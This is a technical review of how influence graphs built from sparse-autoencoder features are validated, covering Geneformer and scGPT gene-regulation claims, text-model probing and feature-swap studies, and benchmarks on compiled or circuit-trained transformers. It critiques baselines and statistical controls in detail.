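Whether a feature counts as unlabelled also depends on the labelling method. The atlas assigned labels from the 20 genes on which a feature was most active. In the exhaustive run, Kendiukhov used the 50 genes whose embeddings were closest to the feature's direction.

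### Effects on the labelled genes

The Kendiukhov atlas contains a more direct test of the labels, which measures how ablating a feature changes the model's output instead of later features. Kendiukhov ablated each of 50 well-labelled features at Geneformer's layer 11 in 200 cells. If a feature represents mitochondria, for example, removing it should change the model's predictions more for mitochondrial genes than for other genes. The measure is the ratio of the two changes.

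The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The highest was 114.5, for a feature labeled "negative regulation of cell differentiation".

Part of this result follows from the design of the test. Ablation changes the residual stream only at tokens where the feature is active, and the feature is labeled using the genes where it is most active. Predictions for those genes would therefore change most even if the database term described the feature poorly. A better control group would be genes outside the term on which the feature is equally active.

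The very high ratios come from tiny denominators. For the feature with a ratio of 114.5, predictions changed by −0.208 for the labelled genes and by 0.002 for the rest. Of the ten features Kendiukhov lists, a mitotic spindle feature had the largest effect, with changes of −2.799 and −0.367, but its ratio was only 7.6. Kendiukhov also points out that the average change was 23 times as large for labelled genes as for others (−0.116 against −0.005). The spindle feature alone accounts for almost half of the average for labelled genes.

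The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, so the labelled genes were affected no more than the others. But Kendiukhov had not saved the expression values and had to give scGPT a value of 1.0 for every gene. Results from this input show very little about how the model processes real cells, so they aren't good evidence for or against the labels.

### Agreement between Geneformer and scGPT

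To compare the two models, Kendiukhov replaced each feature with a Gene Ontology process and listed the pairs of processes joined by at least one edge. The three Geneformer graphs contain 13,698 such pairs and scGPT's contains 3,511, with 1,142 in common. Kendiukhov shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found 107.3 common pairs on average, so the real overlap is 10.6 times the chance level.

This is the best result in the preprint because it is the only claim about agreement between processes that has a null model. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, but it is difficult to work out what the shuffle removed.

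Kendiukhov used the same rule and databases to choose the source features in both models. The rule favours processes with many well-studied genes, so the source features in both models tend to represent the same processes. "Golgi Organization", for example, is the source in five of the 20 leading common pairs. It is Geneformer's largest hub and one of scGPT's largest, with thousands of targets in each. Two hubs of this size will reach features with most of the common labels, so the two graphs will share many pairs with "Golgi Organization" as the source.

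If the shuffle moved labels freely among all features, it would have broken up this overlap between the sources. The labelled edges cover 1,126 processes, and the three Geneformer graphs have at most 300 source features between them, so if processes were equally common, a random process would be among Geneformer's sources at most about 27% of the time. For an upper estimate of the effect, suppose that every scGPT source process in the real data is also a Geneformer source process. A shuffle that kept the sources in place would then produce nearly four times as many common pairs by chance, or about 400, and the enrichment would fall from 10.6 to about 2.8.

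The sources probably don't overlap completely, which would put the enrichment between these two figures. So the choice of sources may well not explain all of the agreement. Even so, Geneformer and scGPT both learned from large collections of human expression data, in which the same groups of genes rise and fall together.

Kendiukhov labels 303 of the common pairs (26.5%) "high-confidence" because their average effect exceeds 1 in both models. Among all edges, 65.2% exceed 1 in scGPT and 41.4% do in Geneformer's main graph. If edge strengths in the two models were unrelated, about 27% would exceed 1 in both. This comparison is rough because it treats averages over several edges like single edges, but it provides no evidence that the models agree on which links are strong.

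The preprint also reports that disease-related process pairs are 3.59 times as likely as others to appear in both models. But the keywords that define a disease-related process are broad enough to cover 1,073 of the 1,126 processes. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and puts more weight on the comparison with the other 53. Those 53 presumably differ in other ways too. They have a median of three edges, compared with 14 for the disease-related processes, and a process with few edges has fewer chances to appear in both graphs.

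### The order of biological processes

The 300 forward edges that Kendiukhov found from DNA-repair to cell-cycle features can't confirm that Geneformer's layers follow the biological sequence, because ablation only produces edges from earlier to later layers. Some edges also run against the biological order. In one published circuit, a cytokinesis feature at layer 11 affects a spindle-checkpoint feature at layer 15, even though the checkpoint acts before cytokinesis, the final splitting of the cell. Kendiukhov interprets this edge as feedback. If edges in the expected order count as confirmation and edges in the reverse order count as feedback, no edge could count against the claim about ordering.

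The preprint also lists 499 "feedback loops", which are pairs of processes with edges in both directions. They arise because features for both processes exist at several layers. These are not loops in the usual sense, because information can't flow back to an earlier layer in a single pass through Geneformer or scGPT. The graph gives no consistent order for at least those 499 pairs.

Kendiukhov's broader claim is that signalling comes first in the network, then chromatin modification (changes to how DNA is packed), and finally the control of gene expression. The evidence is the average layer at which each process appears, which is 0.1 for MAPK signalling and above 16 for regulation of gene expression. These averages may depend on the choice of sources, because sources come from only a few layers and a single layer-0 source can have thousands of edges. The preprint doesn't explain how it weights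 the averages. The sequence is also less clear than the summary suggests, because histone modification, a form of chromatin modification, has an average layer of 0.4, close to that of MAPK signalling.

Two other measurements by Kendiukhov differ on where regulation appears in Geneformer. In the Kendiukhov atlas, labels from TRRUST are most common in the first four layers, with 150 to 164 matches to transcription factors per layer, and fall to between 87 and 131 in the last four. In the attention study, Kendiukhov ranked gene pairs by attention weight. Agreement with TRRUST was highest late in the network, with an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 15, while agreement with STRING was highest at layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.64. Both patterns can be real because SAE features and attention weights are different parts of the model, but researchers have to specify which part they mean when they say which layers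 handle regulation.

Edges that look like textbook biology are also easy to find. The atlas lists nine examples of the strongest co-activations between layers, measured without any intervention. One links mTORC1 regulation to autophagy, the cell's recycling of its own parts, which mTORC1 is well known to restrain. In five of the nine, the later feature has no label, but the atlas still gives the link a biological interpretation, such as "ER stress cascade". If a link can be interpreted plausibly when only one of its features has a label, then plausible interpretations of the ablation edges are not strong evidence.

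### Stricter matches

By the stricter criterion of at least three shared genes, Kendiukhov found no known link for 80.5% of the 37,088 edges with Gene Ontology labels at both ends. The other 19.5% matched one of the reference's 14,021 links. If those links all lie among the 1,126 processes in the graph, they cover about 2.2% of the possible pairs, so the edges match roughly nine times as often as pairs chosen uniformly at random would. The preprint doesn't mention this difference. Some of it may arise because broad processes share genes with many others and are also the labels that the most features receive. Only a shuffle that keeps each label's frequency could show how much of the difference would remain after accounting for this.

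The agreement disappears at the level of genes. Kendiukhov kept the predicted gene pairs supported by at least two edges or one very strong edge. Only 0.15% of these 975,369 pairs appear in TRRUST or among STRING links scoring at least 0.7.

The predictions' match rate has to be compared with how common such links are among all gene pairs. At this level of confidence, STRING's human network has roughly 240,000 links between nearly 20,000 proteins, which is about 0.12% of all possible pairs. TRRUST's 8,444 relations add less than 0.01 percentage points. Randomly drawn gene pairs would therefore match almost as often as the predictions do.

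A fair comparison would probably be less favourable to the graph. The predictions involve genes that are active in the cells and belong to well-labelled features. Such genes are better studied than average and have more recorded links, so random pairs of them would match more often than 0.12%.

Kendiukhov describes nearly 99% of the predictions as novel, but warns that this doesn't mean the models have discovered new regulation. The gene lists come from co-expression, and there is no particular reason to expect two genes from different lists to interact. That warning seems right, and it applies equally to the 0.15% of predictions that do match.

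### Tests against gene knockdowns

Kendiukhov also tested the predicted gene pairs against the CRISPRi screen in K562 cells, which covers 599 of the source genes.

The results were weak:

| Test | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and measured effects have the same sign | 56.4% | 50% according to Kendiukhov, but possibly about 56% |
| Rank correlation between the sizes of the effects | 0.038 | 0 |
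| Knocked-down genes whose predicted targets respond unusually often (p < 0.05) | 36 of 599 | about 30 |

The sign agreement may be no better than chance. With 80% negative edges, as in Geneformer's K562 graph, unrelated signs would agree about 56% of the time if roughly 61% of the measured responses were decreases. The preprint doesn't report that share. Agreement is 57.3% for pairs based on links common to both models, but these pairs could also have a different mix of signs.

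The rank correlation is 0.038, so the predicted ranks account for about 0.14% of the variation in the measured ranks (0.038² ≈ 0.0014). The p-value is below 10⁻⁹², but in so large a sample this means only that the correlation is unlikely to be exactly zero. The p-value is also too small, because the pairs are not independent.

In the last test, 36 of 599 genes passed the p < 0.05 threshold. If the predictions were no better than chance, about 30 genes would pass on average, and 36 or more would pass about 15% of the time. Kendiukhov did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, and the excess of six genes would not be significant after correction.

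Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which processes go together, but not which gene controls which. The first claim relies on the shared terms and the overlap between models, but nobody has properly measured how much of either would occur by chance. The second claim is better supported, although the test was not ideal. The predictions combine all four graphs, including one from scGPT on healthy tissue, while the experiment used K562 cells. Also, a knockdown removes one gene's product from a real cell, whereas ablation removes a pattern that may involve dozens of genes. An edge could be correct about Geneformer and still fail to predict what happens in the cell.

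### Transcription factors and their targets

Another test in the Kendiukhov atlas uses the same screen and examines features without ablating them. Turning down a gene in a real cell changes the cell's expression profile, which changes the input to Geneformer. If the model has learned which genes a transcription factor controls, the features that respond when the factor is turned down should involve its known targets.

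Kendiukhov tested 100 knocked-down genes, 48 of which are transcription factors in TRRUST, using 20 cells for each. For 92 genes, at least one layer-11 feature changed significantly. But only three of the 48 transcription factors (about 6%) had unusually many of their known targets among the top genes of the responding features. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

SAEs trained on both K562 and healthy cells did little better:

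| SAEs | Layer | Factors with a specific response |
|---|---|---|
| K562 only | 11 | 3 of 48 |
| K562 and healthy tissue | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| K562 and healthy tissue | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| K562 and healthy tissue | 11 | 5 of 48 |
| K562 and healthy tissue | 17 | 1 of 48 |

The preprint doesn't give the threshold for a specific response. If it was p < 0.05 for each factor, we would expect 2.4 specific responses out of 48 by chance. The four mixed SAEs together have 10 out of 192, or 5.2%, which is about what we would expect at that threshold if none of them were real.

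At layer 11, the K562 SAE gave specific responses for MAX, PHB2 and SRF, and the mixed SAE gave them for ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB. No factor appears in both lists, which is also evidence against a real signal, since a real signal should have produced some overlap. This evidence is weak by itself, because two random lists of these sizes would share no factors about 70% of the time.

Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs doesn't follow from the small difference between the two sets of SAEs, because the test itself could be the limitation. On average, fewer than three features responded to each knockdown, and each feature has a list of only 20 top genes. TRRUST records a little over ten targets for the average factor. Among 10,000 genes, a random list of 20 would include one of ten targets about 2% of the time, so a single matching gene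 could be enough for a "specific" response. A model with perfect knowledge of regulation might still fail the test if its features grouped genes differently.

Running the same test on the cells' measured expression, without any model, would help settle this. If the known targets of these factors don't stand out in the real data from 20 cells, no model could have passed the test.

### Attention weights and simple gene statistics

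The attention study, which Kendiukhov posted in February 2026, tests whether the attention weight between two genes predicts that one will respond when the other is turned down. It does not use influence graphs. It is useful here mainly because it includes the kind of baseline that studies of those graphs lack.

Kendiukhov compared attention with correlation and with the same three statistics of the responding gene as before (variance, average expression and the share of cells in which it goes undetected). The AUROC values were:

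| Predictor | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

In K562 cells, attention predicted the responses no better than correlation, even though Geneformer had learned from millions of cells and the correlations came from only 2,000. In RPE1 cells, attention was clearly better than correlation. The gene statistics predict the responses far better than attention does, and adding attention to them changes the AUROC by less than 0.001 in both cell lines. Attention mostly picks out genes that respond to almost any knockdown, so its advantage over correlation in RPE1 is not evidence that Geneformer learned about regulation there.

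One result for K562 doesn't fit easily with this. Kendiukhov also matched each responding gene with five non-responding genes that had similar statistics. Attention still scored 0.609, well above 0.5, but again added nothing to the gene statistics. If the matching had worked perfectly, the statistics would have had little predictive power left, and a predictor at 0.609 should have added something. Probably the matching was imperfect, or the two calculations combine the knockdowns differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a small pairwise signal in the attention weights remains possible.

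Kendiukhov supports the negative result with an ablation experiment that is less convincing than it looks. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and the complete model has an AUROC of 0.704. Removing the 50 heads whose weights agree best with TRRUST left it at 0.701. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the apparently regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

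The starting value of 0.704 is the score of the attention weights at layer 13. If Kendiukhov measured all the scores there, removing parts of later layers could not have changed them. This would explain why removing every head at layer 14, or the MLP block at layer 15, left the score exactly the same. It could also explain the difference between the two groups of heads. Agreement with TRRUST is strongest in late layers, so many of the 50 heads probably lie beyond layer 13, while most random heads lie before it. The experiment would need to be repeated with a score taken from the model's final output.

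The study also has no positive control, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, so nobody has shown that the procedure would detect real regulatory knowledge if a model had it. The gene statistics do show that responses to knockdowns are predictable, which makes experimental noise less likely to fully explain the near-zero correlation for the influence graphs.

The influence graphs have not been tested this way. The test would involve ranking the possible responders to each of the 599 knocked-down genes by their predicted effects, then checking whether the ranking adds anything to the three gene statistics. The rank correlation was 0.038 without controlling for those statistics, so the ranking would probably add very little.

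## Text models compared with lexical and factual references

For a language model, the ablation graph would be compared with WordNet, ConceptNet or Wikidata. No study of a text model appears to have made this comparison edge by edge. The closest studies use dictionaries, lists of facts or textbooks, but mostly at other stages.

A reference can have three uses in such a study:

- It can choose the features, as when a researcher keeps only those that distinguish synonyms from unrelated words.
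- It can label the features, as when a researcher names one "Texas" because it is active on that word.
- It can test the edges, after the researcher has settled the features and their labels.

Only the last of these validates the graph. If a researcher keeps only features that distinguish synonyms, the graph will be about synonyms regardless of how the model uses those features.

### References that choose the features

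*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) uses WordNet to choose features in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (a link to a more general word) and hyponymy (a link to a more specific one). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each relation with a weighted sum of the model's activations. At its best layer in Llama 3.1, the probe identified 98% of antonyms but only 74% of synonyms.

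For each relation, they then selected the SAE features with the largest weights in a probe, 256 for Llama 3.1 and 296 for the smaller models, out of 32,768. They injected these features into sentences with unrelated words, and separately ablated them in sentences where the relation was present. The results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Relation | Net share switching to the relation after injection | Share losing the relation after ablation | Standardised change in the probe's margin after ablation |
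|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% | −0.35 |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% | −0.94 |

The effects were much weaker in the smaller models. Injection switched at most 25% of pairs in Pythia and 9% in GPT-2, and ablation removed the relation from at most 21% and 14%, respectively.

Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is spread redundantly over many features, while hyponymy relies on a compact set. The strength of this asymmetry depends on the measure. Ablation reduced the probe's margin about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy, but the shares of pairs that lost their relation were fairly close, at 41% and 35%.

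The direction each label refers to is also unclear. The dataset description gives "dog → animal" as hypernymy, but a later word-order test gives "The word animal relates to dog" as an example of the same relation. Anyone comparing the result with the direction of WordNet's links would have to resolve this first.

A more basic limitation is that the effects are changes in the probe's scores. Zeroing a feature changes a linear score by the feature's weight times its activation. With a weight of 3 and an activation of 2, the score falls by 6, regardless of how the rest of the model would have responded. Since Diera and Scherp chose the features with the largest weights, we would expect those features to have large effects and random features to have much smaller ones (they had under a tenth of the effect). Diera and Scherp reasonably claim only "probe-level" causality. They used WordNet to choose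 and label features, and did not test edges between them.

A textbook's chapters can also act as a reference. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) ran a biology textbook through a language model and linked SAE features that tend to be active in the same sentences. They treat the chapters as an external test of the graph because they didn't use chapter labels to lay it out. Edges between features that belonged mainly to the same chapter made up 87% of the total edge weight.

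However, chapters did influence which features entered the graph, because the filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. Two features active in the same sentence are necessarily active in the same chapter, so a high figure is likely even if the model does nothing with these features. The obvious baseline is a graph of ordinary words from the same book, filtered in the same way, because words such as "mitosis" and "chromosome" will often share a sentence and a chapter regardless of the model.

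Winnicki and colleagues also drew a directed graph from layer 20 to layer 21. An edge requires both features to be active, along with a transcoder unit that reads from a direction similar to the first feature's and writes in a direction similar to the second's. They didn't ablate anything, and they say the edges are not a literal claim about unique causal structure.

One of their examples shows how matching features to a lexical database could go wrong. A feature described as "yellow" had an edge to one described as "national park", and the sentences behind the edge were mostly about Yellowstone. Matching the first feature to the colour in WordNet would cause this sensible edge to be counted as an error.

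### Facts tested through the model's answers

Studies of factual knowledge usually measure what the model answers. In 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger used RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, to test whether some features in four public sets of SAEs for GPT-2 small carried a city's country and others its continent. They trained a selector to pick features that, when swapped between two cities, would change one fact without changing the other. The SAEs struggled to match a baseline that swapped ordinary neurons, and none came close to the performance of directions learned specifically for the task. Chaudhary and Geiger used the facts to select features and score answers, but did not test any edges between features.

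Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) later got much stronger control by intervening on groups of features in a larger model. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, they studied Gemma-2-2B's knowledge of the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. Their task was easier because they replaced one country with another as a whole and didn't have to separate the facts about a country from each other.

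They grouped features by co-activation. For each prompt, they linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, removed features active in more than 1% of general text, and took each connected cluster as a candidate module. This criterion is loose for rare features, because two features active only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, regardless of their strengths or whether one affects the other.

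The modules clearly affect the model's answers. Ablating the China module in a question about China's capital replaced "Beijing" with other capitals, with Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Ablating one module and amplifying another redirected the answer as follows:

| What the intervention changed | Whole modules | Most influential single features |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Type of fact | 93% | 83% |
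| Both | 90% | 75% |

The second column is a useful baseline, but a module contains many more than one feature, and Deng and colleagues don't report results for a random group of the same size. Success was also lower on other tasks. When the model had to give a verb's synonym or past tense, for example, changing both the verb and the task worked only 19% of the time.

The researchers selected the country and fact modules by hand, looking for those whose ablation changed the answers in the expected way. They then tested the modules with differently worded prompts, so the success rates do not simply repeat the selection results. But they had used the facts to help choose the modules, and they changed whole modules at once in the tests, so an individual edge inside the China module could be wrong without affecting any of these figures.

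Inaccurate feature descriptions would make it hard to test those edges against Wikidata. Deng and colleagues found that no module for Spain had a feature whose published description mentioned Spain, while some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. A comparison based on these descriptions would miss real country features and add false ones. Deng and colleagues also tried questions about animal taxonomy, which WordNet records, but Gemma-2-2B couldn't answer them reliably.

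*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) has the best controls of these factual studies. Birardi and Paulo start with an attribution graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph traces the influence of features on the model's answer. They then measure how the features respond to a few related prompts, and group those that respond to the same word in the same way. In the June 2026 version, this puts 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups with names such as "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". The "Say (Austin)" group contains features that are active just before the model produces "Austin".

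They then test the groups by swapping states. To change a Texas answer to a California one, they suppress the Texas features and amplify the California features, then check whether "Sacramento" appears in the continuation. The suppression is stronger than an ordinary ablation because it subtracts twice each feature's contribution.

Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the swap succeeded 72.8% of the time. Random features, matched in number and layer, succeeded 0.7% of the time, and features chosen for their high influence in the graph succeeded 4.2% of the time. The 72.8% is slightly inflated because it counts the best of seven combinations of labelled city, state and capital features for each pair. When all three kinds were used for every pair, with a search for the best strength, the success rate was 43.1%. The random sets had the same search and three attempts per pair, so the labelled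 features still did much better.

The method worked less consistently in other domains. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names, compared with at most 7.6% for random features. Some failures came from misleading labels. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the "company" features made the model output the product name, "Rift", instead of the correct answer, the founder Palmer Luckey.

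The most relevant result for an influence graph came from swapping only the state features and leaving the features for both capitals to respond on their own. The target state's capital still appeared in 24.1% of pairs at a fixed strength, so the "California" features carry something the model can turn into "Sacramento". This isn't quite a test of an edge, because Birardi and Paulo measured the answer and not a later Sacramento feature. They had also kept only features with a substantial influence on the original answer, so the "California" features came from a graph that already led to "Sacramento". They used the known facts to create the prompts and score the answers, and took the labels from the related prompts.

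### Edges between grammatical features

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did measure edges from feature to feature. They used pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and asked how Pythia-70M carries the number of the noun to the verb. Their intervention gives a feature the value it has in the other prompt. The strength of an edge is

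strength = (target after the swap − target normally) / (target in the other prompt − target normally)

Suppose the target's activation is 8 in the plural prompt and 2 in the singular one. If setting the source to its value in the singular prompt lowers the target from 8 to 3.5, the strength is (3.5 − 8) / (2 − 8) = 0.75. The source then accounts for three-quarters of the natural difference. One real edge with this average strength runs from a plural-noun feature in the first layer to a feature in the last layer that helps select plural verbs.

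This measure avoids the main problem with Kendiukhov's d because a tiny but consistent change gets a strength near zero, as long as the target differs substantially between the two prompts. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept edges with a strength above 0.2 and removed any that fell below 0.2 when they held the features in between at their normal values. Kendiukhov's graphs lack this test for a direct effect.

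They found that an intervention can give a misleading picture of what a feature normally does. Raising one feature in the fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs, but its normal activation depended on whether the noun inside the relative clause was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it for agreement with the main subject. They therefore also required a feature's normal activation to differ between singular and plural prompts.

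The filters used English grammar to select features, keeping only those related to number, but grammar didn't predict the results in detail. Solinsky and Pakhomov also expected features for singular nouns, but three of their four sets of sentences produced only plural ones, which suggests that the model treats singular as the default. The edges have good causal support, but there was no external network to compare them with, since WordNet doesn't record that plural nouns take plural verbs.

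### Does "Texas" act on "Austin"?

Suppose a researcher runs the Dallas prompt, ablates a "Texas" feature and sees the activation of a later "Austin" feature fall from 6 to 4. Wikidata lists Austin as the capital of Texas, so the edge from "Texas" to "Austin" has a matching link. The match is not evidence for the edge's direction, because Wikidata also has a "capital of" link from Austin to Texas.

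Several other explanations would produce the same edge:

| What else could lower "Austin" | Control |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size lowers it | Ablate random features with similar strength at the same layer and tokens |
| The two features have similar directions, so the second is partly a copy | Subtract the "Texas" vector directly at the later layer, without running the layers in between |
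| The "Texas" feature represents US states in general | Ablate it in prompts about other states and see whether their capitals fall too |
| The model associates Texas with all its cities | Compare the fall in "Austin" with the fall in "Houston" when both are active |
| The "Austin" feature only prepares the next word, so it falls whenever the model is less sure | Repeat the ablation in text that discusses Austin but where the next word is something else |
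| Another feature pushed "Austin" out of the SAE's top k | Compare the scores before the selection |
| "Texas" acts only through a third feature | Hold the features in between at their normal values |

With the last of these, the influence would still be real, but indirect. The others would change what the edge means or remove it.

The random control is especially important when the evidence is a fall in activation. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they hardly ever produced the intended new answer. So if "Austin" falls, the ablation may just have disrupted the model. A rise in "Sacramento" after amplifying "California" in the same prompt would be better evidence.

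Association is harder to rule out, because Texas and Austin often appear together in text. The test is more informative for states whose capital is not their best-known city. In a prompt about the capital of Illinois, ablating the "Illinois" feature should lower "Springfield" more than "Chicago" if the edge represents the capital relation. The researcher could then change the prompt to ask for the largest city and check whether the larger effect moves to "Chicago".

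Testing many states does not by itself solve the problem. With 50 state features and 50 capital features, there are 2,500 possible edges, and Wikidata links 50 of these pairs, or 2%. If each prompt concerns one state, usually only that state's feature and its capital's feature are active. Ablating "Texas" can't lower "Sacramento" if "Sacramento" is already at zero. Every edge found could therefore match Wikidata, a 50-fold enrichment over chance, even if each ablation only weakened whatever else was active.

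A fairer test needs prompts in which the wrong edges are possible. For example, a prompt could mention Dallas and Fresno and ask for the capitals of both states. "Texas", "California", "Austin" and "Sacramento" should all be active at some point in the answer, and two of the four possible state-to-capital edges match Wikidata. If ablating either state feature lowered both capital features equally, the precision would be 50%, as expected by chance. If ablating each state feature mainly affected its own capital, the edges would reflect the factual relation, and the controls in the table could narrow down the mechanism.

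The test should also include facts the model gets wrong. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-2 confuses Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, with the country's capital. A graph that correctly described this mistake might have an edge from "Nigeria" to "Lagos" when the prompt asks for the capital. That edge would count as an error when scored against Wikidata's capital relation.

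## Tests on models whose computation is known

To check whether an influence edge reflects the model's computation and not just a relationship in the world, a researcher needs a model whose internal steps are known. The researcher can either write the weights directly or train a network to follow a prescribed circuit (the components and connections that produce a behaviour).

### Compiling a program into a transformer

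RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer without training. Operations that combine tokens become attention heads, operations on a single token become MLP blocks, and each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream.

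For example, a program could calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. An MLP block sets a variable called is_x to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. An attention head averages is_x over all tokens up to the current one.

For the sequence x, a, c, x, the values of is_x are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If SAEs found one feature for each token type and each variable, Kendiukhov's ablation procedure should give these results:

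| Ablated feature | Later feature | Edge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" token | is_x | yes, negative | The MLP block computes is_x from the token |
| is_x | fraction | yes, negative | The attention head averages is_x |
| "x" token | fraction | yes, negative | The effect passes through is_x |
| "x" token | "x" token, later layer | yes, negative | The residual stream carries a copy forward |
| "a" token | is_x | no | is_x is 0 at "a" anyway |

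Knowing the true edges can reveal faults in the procedure itself. If only half of the test sequences contain an "x", ablation changes nothing in the other half, so the consistency can't exceed 0.5 and all four true edges fail Kendiukhov's threshold of 0.7. The threshold is the only possible cause here, whereas an edge missing from a comparison with TRRUST could also be missing because of the model or the database.

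Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that their variables are categorical and orthogonal to each other, and that their attention is all-or-nothing. An SAE therefore has no superposed features to separate. The weights are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, could train another network to recover the programs from them. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled models harder to analyze by compressing them with gradient descent, which produces superposition.

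### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 transformers trained to follow known circuits. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and the other follows the published circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI), the name-completion task in Munigety's study.

Training swaps values between runs. For example, the program's variable is_x is 0, 1, 0 for the sequence a, x, c and 1, 1, 0 for x, x, a. Replacing the first set of values with the second changes the program's output for a, x, c from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 1, 1, 2/3. Each variable in the program has an assigned component in the network, and training pushes the network to make the same change when the researchers swap the output of the component assigned to is_x.

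The network could still perform part of the computation in components that have no assigned variable. InterpBench therefore uses strict interchange intervention training, which also trains those components so that swapping their outputs has no effect. Ablation tests confirmed that this method produced the intended circuits, even where the ordinary version failed.

When a model's computation is known, researchers know which component computes each variable but not which direction represents it, so an SAE still has to find the direction. Researchers can then match features to variables by comparing each feature's activations with each variable's values on many inputs, which is more reliable than inferring a label from a feature's top 20 genes.

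Listing the correct edges is difficult. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted InterpBench's circuits into a form that specifies every connection. One listed circuit had 30 edges, but the converted version needed 587 to reproduce its behaviour, because each component's output also reaches many later components directly. The same influence graph would get very different precision scores against these two lists.

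### Scoring features against known variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) compares mechanistic interpretability methods on a common benchmark of four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. Another tests whether the method's features match a variable the task requires. To score a match, researchers change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

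SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons on the second test. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to learn directions for a chosen variable. SAE training doesn't use that variable, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage against distributed alignment search but not against neurons. The result is another reason not to infer a feature's effects from its label, though it doesn't show that edges between SAE features are wrong.

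*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports a similar problem in models trained on artificial languages. SAEs found meaningful features, but intervening on them didn't have the intended effects. A modified training objective produced features with predictable effects.

In these models, the researchers know the rules of the language but not how the network applies them. The rules are like a reference network with no gaps or errors. Features could match the rules without having the expected causal role, so a perfect version of TRRUST would not be enough to establish what Geneformer's features do.

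### Matched features that never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested SAE features in a toy model where the true directions are known. The model compresses 32 inputs, x, into a vector of eight numbers, h, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input is zero 95% of the time, and the training loss gives some inputs more weight than others. The trained model ignores the ten least important inputs and represents the other 22, each as a column of W.

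Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on h. An input counts as recovered if an SAE feature's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true direction. In the ablation test, only one input is on, and Bal zeroes its matched SAE feature. The score, specificity, is the fall in the correct output divided by the average change in the other outputs. In the steering test, Bal forces the SAE feature on while the input is off.

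Bal compared a good SAE (k = 4) with a deliberately poor one (k = 13), and later retrained both with settings that make the computation repeatable:

| | First run | Deterministic re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Good SAE: inputs recovered | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Good SAE: causally inert matches | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Good SAE: median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 133.8 |
| Poor SAE: inputs recovered | about 11% | 18 of 22 (82%) |
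| Poor SAE: causally inert matches | 17 of 22 (77%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Poor SAE: median ablation specificity | 0 | 68.3 |

A match is "causally inert" if the SAE feature never activates when its input is on, which means that ablating it has no effect.

The abstract wrongly presents the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 similarity threshold. It is the share of all 22 best matches that were inert (17 of 22). An SAE that recovers 11% of its inputs has only two or three matches above the threshold, and Bal names just one of the 17 inert features as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. It isn't surprising that poor matches often fail to activate.

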